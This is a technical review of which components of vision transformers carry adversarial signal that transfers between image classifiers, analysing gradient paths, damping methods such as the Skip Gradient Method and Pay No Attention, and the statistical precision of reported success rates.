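# Which internal components of vision transformers carry transferable adversarial signal

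## Transfer attacks and the parts of a vision transformer

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, computed change to its pixels that makes a neural network assign it to the wrong class, while a person still recognises what it shows. In a transfer attack, someone computes the change using the gradients of one network, the surrogate, and then uses the image against another, the target. Transfer matters for security because an attacker seldom has the weights of the system under attack but can often download a similar network. Transfer is also useful in research because if an image made on the surrogate fools the target, the two networks must have something in common, and researchers can ask which parts of the surrogate carried it.

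Vision transformers are image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Adversarial images made on them with ordinary attacks transfer rather poorly to other models, the targets. Since 2021 researchers have improved transfer by cutting off or damping the gradient at particular components as it flows back through the surrogate, the model used to make the images. When this helps, the removed gradient was probably surrogate-specific signal, meaning that it raised the surrogate's loss but not the targets' loss.

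### Why an image made on one network fools another

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that they transfer between networks. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, then tested the altered images on separately trained networks. In one test on handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. It misclassified none of the images altered with random noise of larger average size, so the errors depended on the specific changes made to the images. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on disjoint halves of the training data.

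There are several compatible explanations for why adversarial images transfer between models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed both neural networks' vulnerability to these images and the transfer across architectures to the networks' largely linear behaviour. Shifting every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to notice can add up to a large change. The same adversarial images will then fool two models whose weights point in similar directions.

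Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave a geometric explanation instead. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but the boundaries are highly non-linear and do not coincide, so each network has regions of error where an image fools it and few others. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations different networks produce for the same image cancels much of the noise and reveals features that a person can recognise. The experiments do not rule out other causes. If either account is right, a perturbation has a part shared between networks and a part specific to one network, and an attack transfers better when more of its limited pixel change goes into the shared part.

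### The attack and its momentum version

The attacker looks for an image $x'$, close to the original $x$, that maximises the surrogate's loss $J$ for the correct class $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In symbols:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint says that no pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than ε. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues spends this whole allowance in one step: it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The iterative version takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

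$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)$$

This update uses only the sign of the gradient, so halving the entire gradient has no effect. Damping works because reducing the contribution of one component inside the network can flip the sign at pixels where that component had outweighed the rest.

Taking more steps makes the attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other models. When Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3, a convolutional network (CNN), as the surrogate, one large step fooled it on 72.3% of images and fooled the related Inception-v4 on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled Inception-v3 on 100% of images and Inception-v4 on 22.8%. The attack overfits to the surrogate because the later steps keep raising the surrogate's loss by exploiting peculiarities of that model. Dong and colleagues compared the process to training, with the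 adversarial image as the model, the surrogate as the training data, and transfer as generalisation.

Their remedy was momentum. The attack keeps a running sum of past gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute values so that no single step dominates, and follows the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

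With the decay factor μ at 1, the value that worked best in their tests, every past gradient counts equally. The success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, and the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%. Later papers on vision transformers call this the momentum iterative method (MIM) and build on it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* when they reran these attacks from a ResNet-50, another convolutional surrogate. The success rates against a vision transformer were 11.9% for the single step, 7.5% for the plain iterative attack and 14.5% with momentum.

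The gain from momentum is better established than the reason for it. Dong and colleagues showed that momentum makes successive updates point in more similar directions, which they suggested carries the image past regions where only the surrogate makes errors. They also suggested that steadier updates make the total perturbation larger. Suppose ε is 16 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6. A pixel value pushed up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 from where it began, while one pushed the same way every time ends 16 away. Size alone does seem to matter. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) added a reward for a larger overall perturbation to the iterative attack without momentum, keeping the same limit per pixel. The average success rate on other transformers rose from 27.0% to 37.8%. Part of the gain from steadying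 the gradient may therefore come from larger changes to the image rather than better-chosen ones.

Attacking several surrogates at once gives clearer evidence that models share part of the adversarial signal. Dong and colleagues used a momentum-based attack to make images on three convolutional networks. Images made on a single network fooled Inception-v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, depending on the network, while images made on all three together fooled it 87.9% of the time. Much of the work on vision transformers tries to get a similar benefit from one surrogate by suppressing the parts of its gradient that other models would not share.

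### One image through a vision transformer

The standard example is ViT-B/16, the base-sized Vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The network adds a learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes the class token as drawing useful information from the patch tokens block by block.

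The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks of the same design. Each block has an attention module followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a block with input $Z$, a matrix with one row per token, computes

$$U = Z + \text{Attention}(Z), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = U + \text{MLP}(U)$$

The plain $Z$ and $U$ in these sums are skip connections, which carry the tokens forward unchanged. The attention and MLP terms are residual branches. During backpropagation, the gradient flows through both the skip connection and the branch, so an attacker can reduce or block the gradient through a branch without stopping it altogether.

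Inside the attention module, three learned weight matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value:

$$Q = ZW^Q, \qquad K = ZW^K, \qquad V = ZW^V$$

The attention weights come from comparing every query with every key, and the output is a weighted mixture of the values:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad Z' = AV$$

Here $D_h$ is the dimension of each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For two tokens, scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Entry $A_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ contributes to the new content of token $i$. A module runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own three matrices, and another linear map combines the heads' outputs. The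 result depends on the input $Z$ through both $V$ and $A$, so the gradient flows back to $Z$ by a value route and an attention-weight route.

After the last block, a linear classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone. The MLPs and skip connections do not mix information between tokens, so the gradient of the loss, which starts at the class token, can reach the patch tokens only through attention. If an attacker blocked both routes through every attention module of ViT-B/16, no gradient would reach the pixels. The token gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to one token's representation at a given point in the network.

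Three other transformers serve as surrogates alongside ViT-B/16. PiT pools its tokens into a smaller grid and makes each token longer as depth increases. CaiT is deeper and inserts the class token only in its later layers. Visformer moves the transformer design towards a convolutional one. These differences limit what an attack can assume. Wei and colleagues point out that some transformers, including PiT-B and Visformer-S, have few or no class tokens, so methods that need one in every block work poorly on them.

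### The protocol that most studies share

Wei and colleagues set up the comparison that later work adopted, using the attack settings of the convolutional literature. They drew 1,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, taking one from each of its 1,000 classes, and required every model to classify the unaltered images correctly. They limited the change to each pixel value to ε = 16 out of 255 and ran the attack for ten steps of 1.6. Their surrogates were ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) followed this design. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues keeps the 1,000 images, the limit and the ten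 steps, but usually uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and has a different set of targets.

The targets fall into three groups:

- **Transformers.** The surrogates serve as targets for one another, and four more models join them: DeiT-B, TNT-S, LeViT-256 and ConViT-B.
- **Undefended convolutional networks.** These are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the 152-layer ResNet-v2.
- **Defended convolutional networks.** Two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2 learned from adversarial images during training.

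The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. Any wrong answer counts, so the models must classify the unaltered images correctly. The black-box average is the mean of this rate over the targets, excluding the surrogate. Including the surrogate inflates the average, since almost every method fools its own surrogate nearly 100% of the time. The protocol has other weaknesses, such as its narrow choice of older convolutional targets, but it makes most of the evidence comparable.

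### The starting point

Using MIM with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, Ming and colleagues report black-box averages of 49.9% on the other seven transformers and 24.9% on the seven convolutional targets. Their rates match those of Zhang and colleagues to the first decimal on all fourteen targets, so the two papers count as one measurement here. The table gives the averages for all four surrogates, calculated from the per-target rates.

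| Surrogate (attack: MIM) | Other transformers | Undefended CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9% | 29.0% | 19.5% |
| PiT-B | 36.7% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 27.2% |
| Visformer-S | 42.5% | 40.8% | 20.5% |

The fooling rate drops steeply from transformers to undefended convolutional networks for images made on ViT-B/16 and CaiT-S/24, but barely drops for images made on Visformer-S, as one might expect from Visformer's partly convolutional design. Rates also vary widely among the targets behind the 49.9% average. ViT-B/16 images fooled CaiT-S/24, DeiT-B and ConViT-B 64% to 66% of the time, TNT-S 50.2% of the time, and PiT-B, Visformer-S and LeViT-256 only 34% to 37% of the time. Transfer is also asymmetric, with ViT-B/16 images fooling PiT-B 34.5% of the time and PiT-B images fooling ViT-B/16 24.7% of the time.

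A low starting rate could mean that the transformer's features have little in common with those of other models, or that the attack makes poor use of them. Naseer and colleagues examined this in 2021 with the DeiT family. MIM images made on the base model (86 million parameters) transferred less well to a ResNet-152 and a large vision transformer than images made on the tiny model (5 million), even though the base model has richer representations. Transfer from the same models improved greatly once the attack also used the class tokens of earlier blocks. This suggests that, at least for DeiT, the shared information was present but the attack used it poorly when it took the gradient from the final output alone.

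### How precise a success rate is

Many of the gains in this literature are a few percentage points, so the sampling error of a success rate matters. Each image counts as 1 if the target misclassifies it and 0 if not, and the rate $p$ is the mean over $n$ images. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.0155$$

for a rate of 60% on 1,000 images, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs roughly three points either way. Taking one image per class makes the true error slightly smaller than this formula suggests. Near 20% the standard error is about 1.3 points.

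It is tempting to think that averaging over seven targets turns 1,000 trials into 7,000 and shrinks the error accordingly. That would hold if the outcomes were independent, but every target receives the same images, and some pictures are easier to push into a wrong class than others whatever the model. If each pair of targets has correlation ρ between its outcomes, and all $K$ targets have the same success rate, the standard error of the average is

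$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

For seven targets at 60%, this gives an error of 0.6 points when ρ is 0 and 1.2 points when ρ is 0.5. If all targets failed on exactly the same images, the error would stay at 1.5 points. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of targets would leave an error of 1.1 points, so only more images can bring it towards zero.

In their own run of the MIM baseline from ViT-B/16, Wei and colleagues measured averages of 49.1% on transformers, 35.6% on undefended convolutional networks and 21.5% on defended ones. The transformer and defended-network figures agree with those of Zhang and colleagues within sampling error. The figure for undefended convolutional networks is 6.7 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is only about 2.1 points even on the pessimistic assumption of perfect correlation. The choice of images is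 therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but different versions of the target networks or different image preprocessing might. The gap is larger than many of the improvements claimed in later papers.

Comparisons within one paper are safer, because both attacks start from the same images and much of the random variation cancels. Suppose one attack fools a target on 600 of 1,000 images and another on 630. If the results are treated as separate samples, the three-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. But if the attacks disagree on only 110 images, with the second alone succeeding on 70 and the first alone on 40, the standard error is about 1.0 point and the gain is probably real. This calculation requires the outcome for each image, and the main results tables of Zhang and colleagues and Ming and colleagues list only percentages, so a reader can calculate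 only the larger standard error.

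## The routes a gradient takes through a transformer block

The network's equations alone determine which routes lead from the loss back to the pixels and which changes to the gradient cannot affect the attack. They also limit what a researcher can infer about a component when damping it increases transfer.

### Four paths through each block

Let $J_A$ and $J_M$ be the Jacobians of a block's attention and MLP branches, the matrices of derivatives of each branch's output with respect to its input. If $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient of the loss at the block's output, the chain rule gives the gradient at its input:

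$$g_{\text{in}} = (I + J_A^{T})(I + J_M^{T})\,g_{\text{out}} = g_{\text{out}} + J_A^{T}g_{\text{out}} + J_M^{T}g_{\text{out}} + J_A^{T}J_M^{T}g_{\text{out}}$$

The identity matrices come from the skip connections. The four terms correspond to paths that cross neither branch, only attention, only the MLP, or both. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, with 24 branches in total, so the full product expands into $2^{24}$ paths, about 16.8 million.

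*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this "unraveled view" for convolutional networks with skip connections. It also tested whether the paths depend on one another. Deleting a single residual module from a trained network of 54 modules removes half of all paths, but it did not noticeably change the network's accuracy unless that module reduced the image's resolution. This gives some support for treating paths as separable, at least in convolutional networks. The attacks discussed here are milder than deletion because they leave the forward pass alone, so the surrogate's prediction and every Jacobian stay the same and only the backward sum changes.

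Only attention carries gradient from the class token to the patches, so a path that avoids all 12 attention modules ends at the learned class token and never reaches the image. ViT-B/16 has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ such paths.

### How damping shortens the average path

*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) developed the Skip Gradient Method on convolutional networks. The method multiplies the gradient by a factor γ between 0 and 1 whenever it passes back through a residual branch. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to vision transformers, where the gradient has four paths through a block. The path that skips both branches has a weight of 1, the two paths through a single branch each have a weight of γ, and the path through both has a weight of γ². The main experiments set γ to 0.6, which reduces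 the gradient along the path through both branches to 36% of its original size.

The method multiplies the gradient along a path that crosses $k$ branches by $\gamma^k$, wherever in the network those branches are. The factor is $\gamma$ for a path that crosses only the first branch or only the last. Wu and colleagues describe the method as reducing residual gradients more often in lower layers than in higher ones, but this is true only of gradients that have already passed through higher branches.

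A toy case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose all 24 branches pass on as much gradient as the skip connections beside them, and the attacker damps every branch by a factor $s$. At each junction the skip then has weight 1 and the branch has weight $s$, so the branch receives a share $s/(1+s)$ of the total. The average number of branches crossed, weighting each path by its size, is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{24s}{1+s}$$

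This gives 12 branches without damping, 8 at $s = 0.5$ and 4.8 at $s = 0.25$. Excluding the paths that bypass attention raises the last figure only to 5.0.

In a trained network, some branches carry more of the gradient than others. Veit and colleagues took a trained 54-module network and sent the gradient back along single randomly chosen paths, 1,000 times for each path length. Gradient size fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules crossed. More than 95% of paths cross between 19 and 35 modules, but almost all of the gradient came from the 0.45% of paths that cross between 5 and 17. *On residual network depth* (2025) repeats this account of short paths dominating the gradient.

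The toy case can include this decay. If each branch passes on a fraction $r$ of the gradient, the average path length becomes $24rs/(1+rs)$. Veit and colleagues found that training on paths with an average length of 11.5 modules matched the performance of the full network. In a network of 54 modules, an $r$ near 0.27 would produce that average. The last column of the table applies this value to 24 branches only as an illustration, because it comes from a convolutional network trained on small images.

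| Damping factor $s$ | Average branches crossed, equal weights | Share of weight on paths crossing six or fewer | Average branches crossed, $r = 0.27$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 | 1% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 81% | 1.5 |

Damping shifts weight to shorter paths in both versions, but it has fewer long paths to suppress if the gradient already runs mostly along short ones. The calculation also adds path contributions as positive amounts, whereas in a real network they are vectors, and two large ones can cancel.

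Wang, Mo and colleagues partly derive the claim that short paths transfer better. They take a binary classifier with two inputs and a single residual block, and score an attack by how closely its direction matches the direction that moves an image away from the training distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions on the branch's derivatives, some γ below 1 scores at least as well as no damping. The proof compares the undamped gradient, whose score is below zero apart from a constant, with the limit as γ approaches zero, where the score approaches zero. It therefore gives no reason to prefer moderate damping to nearly removing the branch. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, damping factors below about 0.5 reduced transfer from DenseNets, which are densely connected convolutional networks.

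### The two routes through attention

The attention branch can itself be divided. Both factors in a head's output, $Z' = AV$, depend on the input, so by the product rule a small change in the input changes the output by

$$dZ' = A\,dV + (dA)\,V$$

The first term is the value route: the content of the tokens changes while the mixture stays fixed. The second is the attention-weight route: the mixture changes while the content stays fixed. Wei and colleagues write the same split as a sum of two matrix products and set the derivative of $A$ to zero, which leaves

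$$dZ' \approx A\,(dZ)\,W^V$$

Despite its name, the resulting attack, Pay No Attention, keeps the attention weights in the gradient formula. Token $j$ receives gradient from output $i$ in proportion to $A_{ij}$, so a patch that the surrogate attends to strongly still receives a strong gradient. The attack removes only the part of the gradient that describes how the weights would change if the image changed.

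A head with two tokens, each a single number, makes the difference visible. Let $z = (1, 0)$ and set every query, key and value weight to 1. The first token's scores are $z_1z_1 = 1$ and $z_1z_2 = 0$, so its attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and its output is

$$z'_1 = 0.731 \times 1 + 0.269 \times 0 = 0.731$$

Through the value route, the derivatives of this output with respect to the two tokens are simply the attention weights, (0.731, 0.269).

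The attention-weight route needs one more formula. If $S_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - z'_i)$$

Raising a token's score thus pulls the output towards that token's value. Here the derivatives are $0.731 \times (1 - 0.731) = 0.197$ for the first score and $0.269 \times (0 - 0.731) = -0.197$ for the second. The first score is $z_1^2$, which changes at a rate of $2z_1 = 2$ as $z_1$ changes. The second is $z_1z_2$, which changes at a rate of $z_1 = 1$ as $z_2$ changes. The attention-weight route therefore contributes (0.393, −0.197), and the full gradient is

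$$(0.731,\ 0.269) + (0.393,\ -0.197) = (1.124,\ 0.072)$$

The first token matters about 16 times as much as the second in the full gradient, but only 2.7 times as much through the value route alone. Holding the attention weights constant spreads the gradient more evenly over the tokens in this example, but other inputs can produce other patterns.

Both gradients have the same signs, so an attack that changed these two numbers directly would take the same step with either. If the first token is 2 instead of 1, the full gradient becomes (1.123, −0.053) and the value route alone gives (0.982, 0.018), so the signs for the second token differ. Raising the second token increases its score, which draws weight away from the first token's larger value and lowers the output. The value route leaves out this effect. An attacker who closes the attention-weight route therefore no longer follows the true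 gradient of the surrogate's loss. Closing it can improve transfer only if what the attacker loses on the surrogate matters less on other models.

The attention-weight route divides into queries and keys. In the example with $z = (1, 0)$, half of the first token's 0.393 comes through its query and half through its key. The second token's −0.197 comes entirely through its key, because its query affects only its own output. Similarly, within one attention module of ViT-B/16, a patch can influence the class token's output through the patch's key and value but not its query.

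### Why only relative damping matters

The basic attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole input gradient by a positive number $c$ changes nothing. Momentum could have broken this invariance, because it adds gradients from different steps. For example, if a pixel's gradient is +3 at one step and −1 at the next, the sum is positive. Dividing the first gradient by four would make the sum −0.25, and the pixel would move the other way.

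The normalisation of Dong and colleagues prevents this:

$$\frac{c\,\nabla_x J}{\|c\,\nabla_x J\|_1} = \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}$$

Any uniform factor an attacker applies to the gradient cancels out, even if it changes at every step. In the toy case of 24 equal branches, halving every branch cuts the total path weight to about 0.1% of its original value. That reduction alone does not affect the attack, which can change only through the shift in weight from long paths to short ones.

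Damping one part of the gradient is therefore equivalent to amplifying everything else. At a single junction, with a branch Jacobian $B$,

$$I + sB = s\left(\tfrac{1}{s}I + B\right)$$

Halving the gradient through every branch is the same attack as doubling it through every skip connection, apart from a common factor. If this attack transfers better, a researcher can conclude that the branch gradient was too large relative to the skip gradient, but not whether the branches hurt transfer or the skip connections help it.

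The same reasoning applies when an attack damps several components by different amounts. Token gradient regularisation, by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention weights, by 0.75 at the module that computes queries, keys and values, and by 0.25 at the MLP. The attention-weight route passes through the first two, so its combined factor is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The factor is 0.75 for the value route, 0.25 for the MLP branch and 1 for the skip connection. These factors alone favour the value route over the attention-weight route by four to one. The method also sets extreme token gradients to zero, which Zhang and colleagues justify as a way to reduce variance.

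Every gradient path to the pixels crosses at least one attention module, so damping all attention branches by $s$ gives every useful path at least one factor of $s$. That common factor cancels because the attack is scale-invariant. Damping attention would therefore not change the attack in a transformer with a single block. In one with 12 blocks, a path that crosses $k$ attention modules is effectively scaled by $s^{k-1}$, so as $s$ approaches zero, the attack comes to rely on the paths that cross exactly one. Truncating the whole attention branch sets $s$ to exactly zero, so no gradient reaches the pixels and the attack fails. Wei and colleagues avoid this by leaving the value route open.

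### What a gain from damping shows

If damping a component makes the adversarial images transfer better, the natural conclusion is that the component's gradient contained surrogate-specific signal. This is correct in a simple model where the first coordinate of a vector measures signal shared with the target and the other two measure different kinds of surrogate-specific signal. In this example, the component contributes (2, 0, 4) and the rest of the network contributes (3, 3, 0). The stand-in for transfer is the cosine of the angle between the total gradient and the shared direction, which is 1 when all of the gradient is shared.

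| Gradient used by the attack | Total | Alignment with shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network and whole component | (5, 3, 4) | 0.71 |
| Rest of the network and half the component | (4, 3, 2) | 0.74 |
| Rest of the network only | (3, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| Component only | (2, 0, 4) | 0.45 |

Halving the component improves alignment, even though it supplies two-fifths of the shared signal. Removing it entirely does not, because this also removes that shared signal. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on their DenseNet surrogates and similarly explained that some decay directs the attack towards low-level information that transfers, while too much discards high-level information about the class.

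A gain from damping therefore shows neither that a component lacks transferable signal nor that the signal is concentrated there, although Zhang and colleagues come close to the second claim. When they applied their method to one kind of component at a time, the attention weights gave the largest improvement, and they concluded that "the Attention component contributes the most transferability". Because their method shrinks and deletes gradient at that component, the result is better evidence that the undamped attention gradient hindered transfer.

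Size alone can also produce a gain. If the component's contribution is changed to (6, 0, 6), it has the same even mixture of shared and surrogate-specific signal as the rest of the network but is twice as large. Halving it still raises alignment, from 0.80 to 0.82, because the component dominates the sum and its specific part outweighs the benefit of combining two different sources. If one module produces larger gradients than another, a comparison that damps both by the same factor may partly measure that difference in size.

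### Tests that could locate transferable signal

A researcher can look for transferable signal by keeping one component's gradient and blocking the other routes. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. At each of its last three junctions, they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module, then tested the resulting images on VGG19, a convolutional network without skip connections. The path through all three modules gave the worst attack. Skipping the last two modules raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. This test is more informative than damping alone because it also shows how well images transfer when the gradient must go through the modules.

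Tests that block the gradient through some components are harder to interpret in a vision transformer. If a researcher keeps only the MLPs and skip connections throughout ViT-B/16, no gradient reaches the pixels, whatever information the MLPs hold, because the classifier reads the class token, which receives image information only through attention. One remedy is to restrict the test to part of the network. Wang, Mo and colleagues did this when they repeated the experiment at the last two junctions of a base-sized vision transformer and left the earlier layers unchanged. Another remedy is to keep the value route through attention open in every condition and add one other component at a time. The result then describes that component combined with the value route, since neither would produce the same gradient alone.

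Experiments also need a control for suppression itself. Removing almost any part of the gradient might reduce overfitting to the surrogate, much as randomly switching off units during training helps a network generalise. A fair control would damp random parts of the gradient, over several draws, each matched in size to the component under study. It should match the sizes at the pixels, because two changes of equal size inside the network can have very different effects by the time they reach the image. Only the gain beyond that control would be evidence about the component itself.

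Wei and colleagues' PatchOut attack gives a rough idea of how much random suppression can achieve. At each step, it selects 130 of the 196 patches at random and uses only those patches' perturbations. Adding PatchOut to the iterative attack without momentum raised the average success rate on other transformers from 27.0% to 34.9%. Closing the attention-weight route instead raised it to 42.5%, about twice the gain.

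PatchOut is an imperfect control for that comparison. It acts on the image instead of the gradient inside the attention modules, and it changes the forward pass. It also draws new patches at every step, which may help in a way that keeping the attention-weight route closed throughout does not. Even so, choosing patches at random gains nearly eight points, so an improvement over the undamped attack is a weak basis for singling out a component. If damping attention beats a matched random cut, the attention gradient probably has an unusually high proportion of surrogate-specific signal. It could still carry much of the shared signal, and measuring how much would require a test that keeps the attention gradient while closing other routes.

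## Experiments that close a route for the gradient

### Damping every residual branch

The Skip Gradient Method damps the gradient through all residual branches by the same factor, whatever they compute, and leaves the skip connections alone. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and tested it on eight convolutional surrogates. In attacks on Inception-v3 with 5,000 images and a damping factor of 0.5, it raised the success rate from 26.6% to 44.8% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201. The gain was smallest for ResNet-18, which has the fewest skip connections, where the rate rose from 23.2% to 28.9%. The method also improves transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. When Wang, Mo and colleagues added it to an iterative attack from a ResNet-50, the success rate on the transformer TNT-S rose from 13.3% to 23.9%.

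These gains do not by themselves show that the branches carried surrogate-specific signal, because damping can also help an attack for reasons unrelated to what two models share. Surrogate-specific signal raises the surrogate's loss by definition, so removing it should weaken an attack on the surrogate. But when Wu and colleagues ran the single-step attack with changes of up to 8 allowed in each pixel value, damping the branches made it more successful on the surrogate too. They suggest that a gradient measured at the original image is unreliable over a long step, and that the gradient through the skip connections is more reliable. The advantage disappeared at limits below 2. Iterative attacks on transformers usually change pixel values by 1.6 at a time, so long steps probably explain little of what those attacks gain from damping.

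The method has mixed results on transformer surrogates. Ming and colleagues (2024) added it to the momentum attack, MIM, and measured average black-box success on other transformers. The average rose from 49.9% to 58.9% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and from 36.7% to 61.6% with PiT-B, but fell from 42.5% to 37.3% with Visformer-S. With Visformer-S, the effect varied by target model, as success dropped from 39.6% to 29.5% on ConViT-B but rose from 49.4% to 52.7% on LeViT-256.

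The damping factor may explain the Visformer-S result. Wu and colleagues found that the best factor depends mainly on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, but Ming and colleagues kept each method's original settings. A milder factor might have turned the loss into a gain, so the result is weak evidence that Visformer's branches hold unusually transferable signal.

Against convolutional targets the method achieved little even from ViT-B/16, where the average slipped from 24.9% to 23.5%. Momentum may already have supplied most of the benefit. Wei and colleagues (2021) tested the Skip Gradient Method without momentum, and averages over all four surrogates allow a comparison:

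| Targets | Iterative attack | Iterative attack with damping | MIM | MIM with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 26.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% | 58.9% |
| Convolutional networks | 10.8% | 24.8% | 29.8% | 30.6% |

The first two columns of results are based on rates from Wei and colleagues, and the last two on rates from Ming and colleagues. On convolutional networks, damping more than doubles the success rate without momentum but adds less than a point with it. The effects of the two interventions may therefore partly overlap there, perhaps because both make the gradient steadier from one step to the next. Against transformers, damping adds almost ten points even with momentum.

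The same averages also explain the discrepancy between the two papers' MIM baselines. Wei and colleagues label three figures as results for ViT-B/16 (49.1%, 35.6% and 21.5%), but averaging their main tables over all four surrogates gives the same figures to the second decimal, so the label is probably wrong. The equivalent averages from Ming and colleagues are 49.2%, 36.4% and 21.1%, all within a point of those figures. The apparent gap of 6.7 points on undefended convolutional networks therefore most likely came from comparing one surrogate with four.

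### Closing whole branches at the end of the network

After damping branches, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) tried blocking them completely. They made adversarial images on a base-sized vision transformer with the iterative attack, blocking the gradient at the last attention module, the last MLP or both, and tested the images on VGG19. Blocking both worked best, scoring 2.32 points above the unmodified attack. Blocking attention alone helped more than blocking the MLP alone. They speculate that attention picks up more model-specific features, but the gain is small and was measured on only one target model.

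They also damped attention and MLP branches throughout the network, with a separate factor for each. Moderate damping of attention improved transfer, but suppressing it almost completely pushed success below that of the undamped attack. That drop is weak evidence about where the shared signal lies, because the gradient cannot reach the pixels without crossing an attention module. Damping whole attention branches also cannot separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values they mix.

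### Closing only the attention-weight route

In the Pay No Attention attack, Wei and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged and apply a stop-gradient to the attention weights, so backpropagation treats them as constants. Unlike the Skip Gradient Method, the attack has no damping factor, so the researchers could not have improved its results by tuning one.

They first tested how much of this route an attacker needs to close. They divided the 12 attention modules of ViT-B/16 into three groups, covering blocks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and opened or closed the attention-weight route in each group independently. For each of the $2^3 = 8$ combinations, they ran the plain iterative attack for ten steps on 2,000 images and measured the success rate on other models.

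Success fell as more groups had the route open, from 42.47% with it closed everywhere to 29.92% with it open everywhere. If the trend holds across all the combinations, closing the route helps at more than one depth.

A second experiment combined Pay No Attention with the other two parts of Wei and colleagues' attack (PatchOut and the reward for a larger overall perturbation). It again used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, with 2,000 images. The table gives success rates with the attention-weight route open and closed.

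| Other parts in use | Transformers, open | Transformers, closed | Undefended CNNs, open | Undefended CNNs, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97% | 42.47% | 10.63% | 18.75% |
| Size reward | 37.79% | 49.69% | 16.55% | 22.36% |
| Size reward and PatchOut | 48.82% | 59.15% | 24.55% | 36.23% |

On defended convolutional networks, closing the route alone raised success from 5.50% to 10.97%.

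The starting figure for transformers, 26.97%, does not match the 29.92% that the paper's introduction gives for the eight-path test, though both places give 42.47% with the route closed. The open-route figures probably come from different runs. The gain is either 12.6 or 15.5 points. Both are much larger than the standard error, which is about 1.1 points for a rate near 42% on 2,000 images, so the discrepancy does not undermine the finding.

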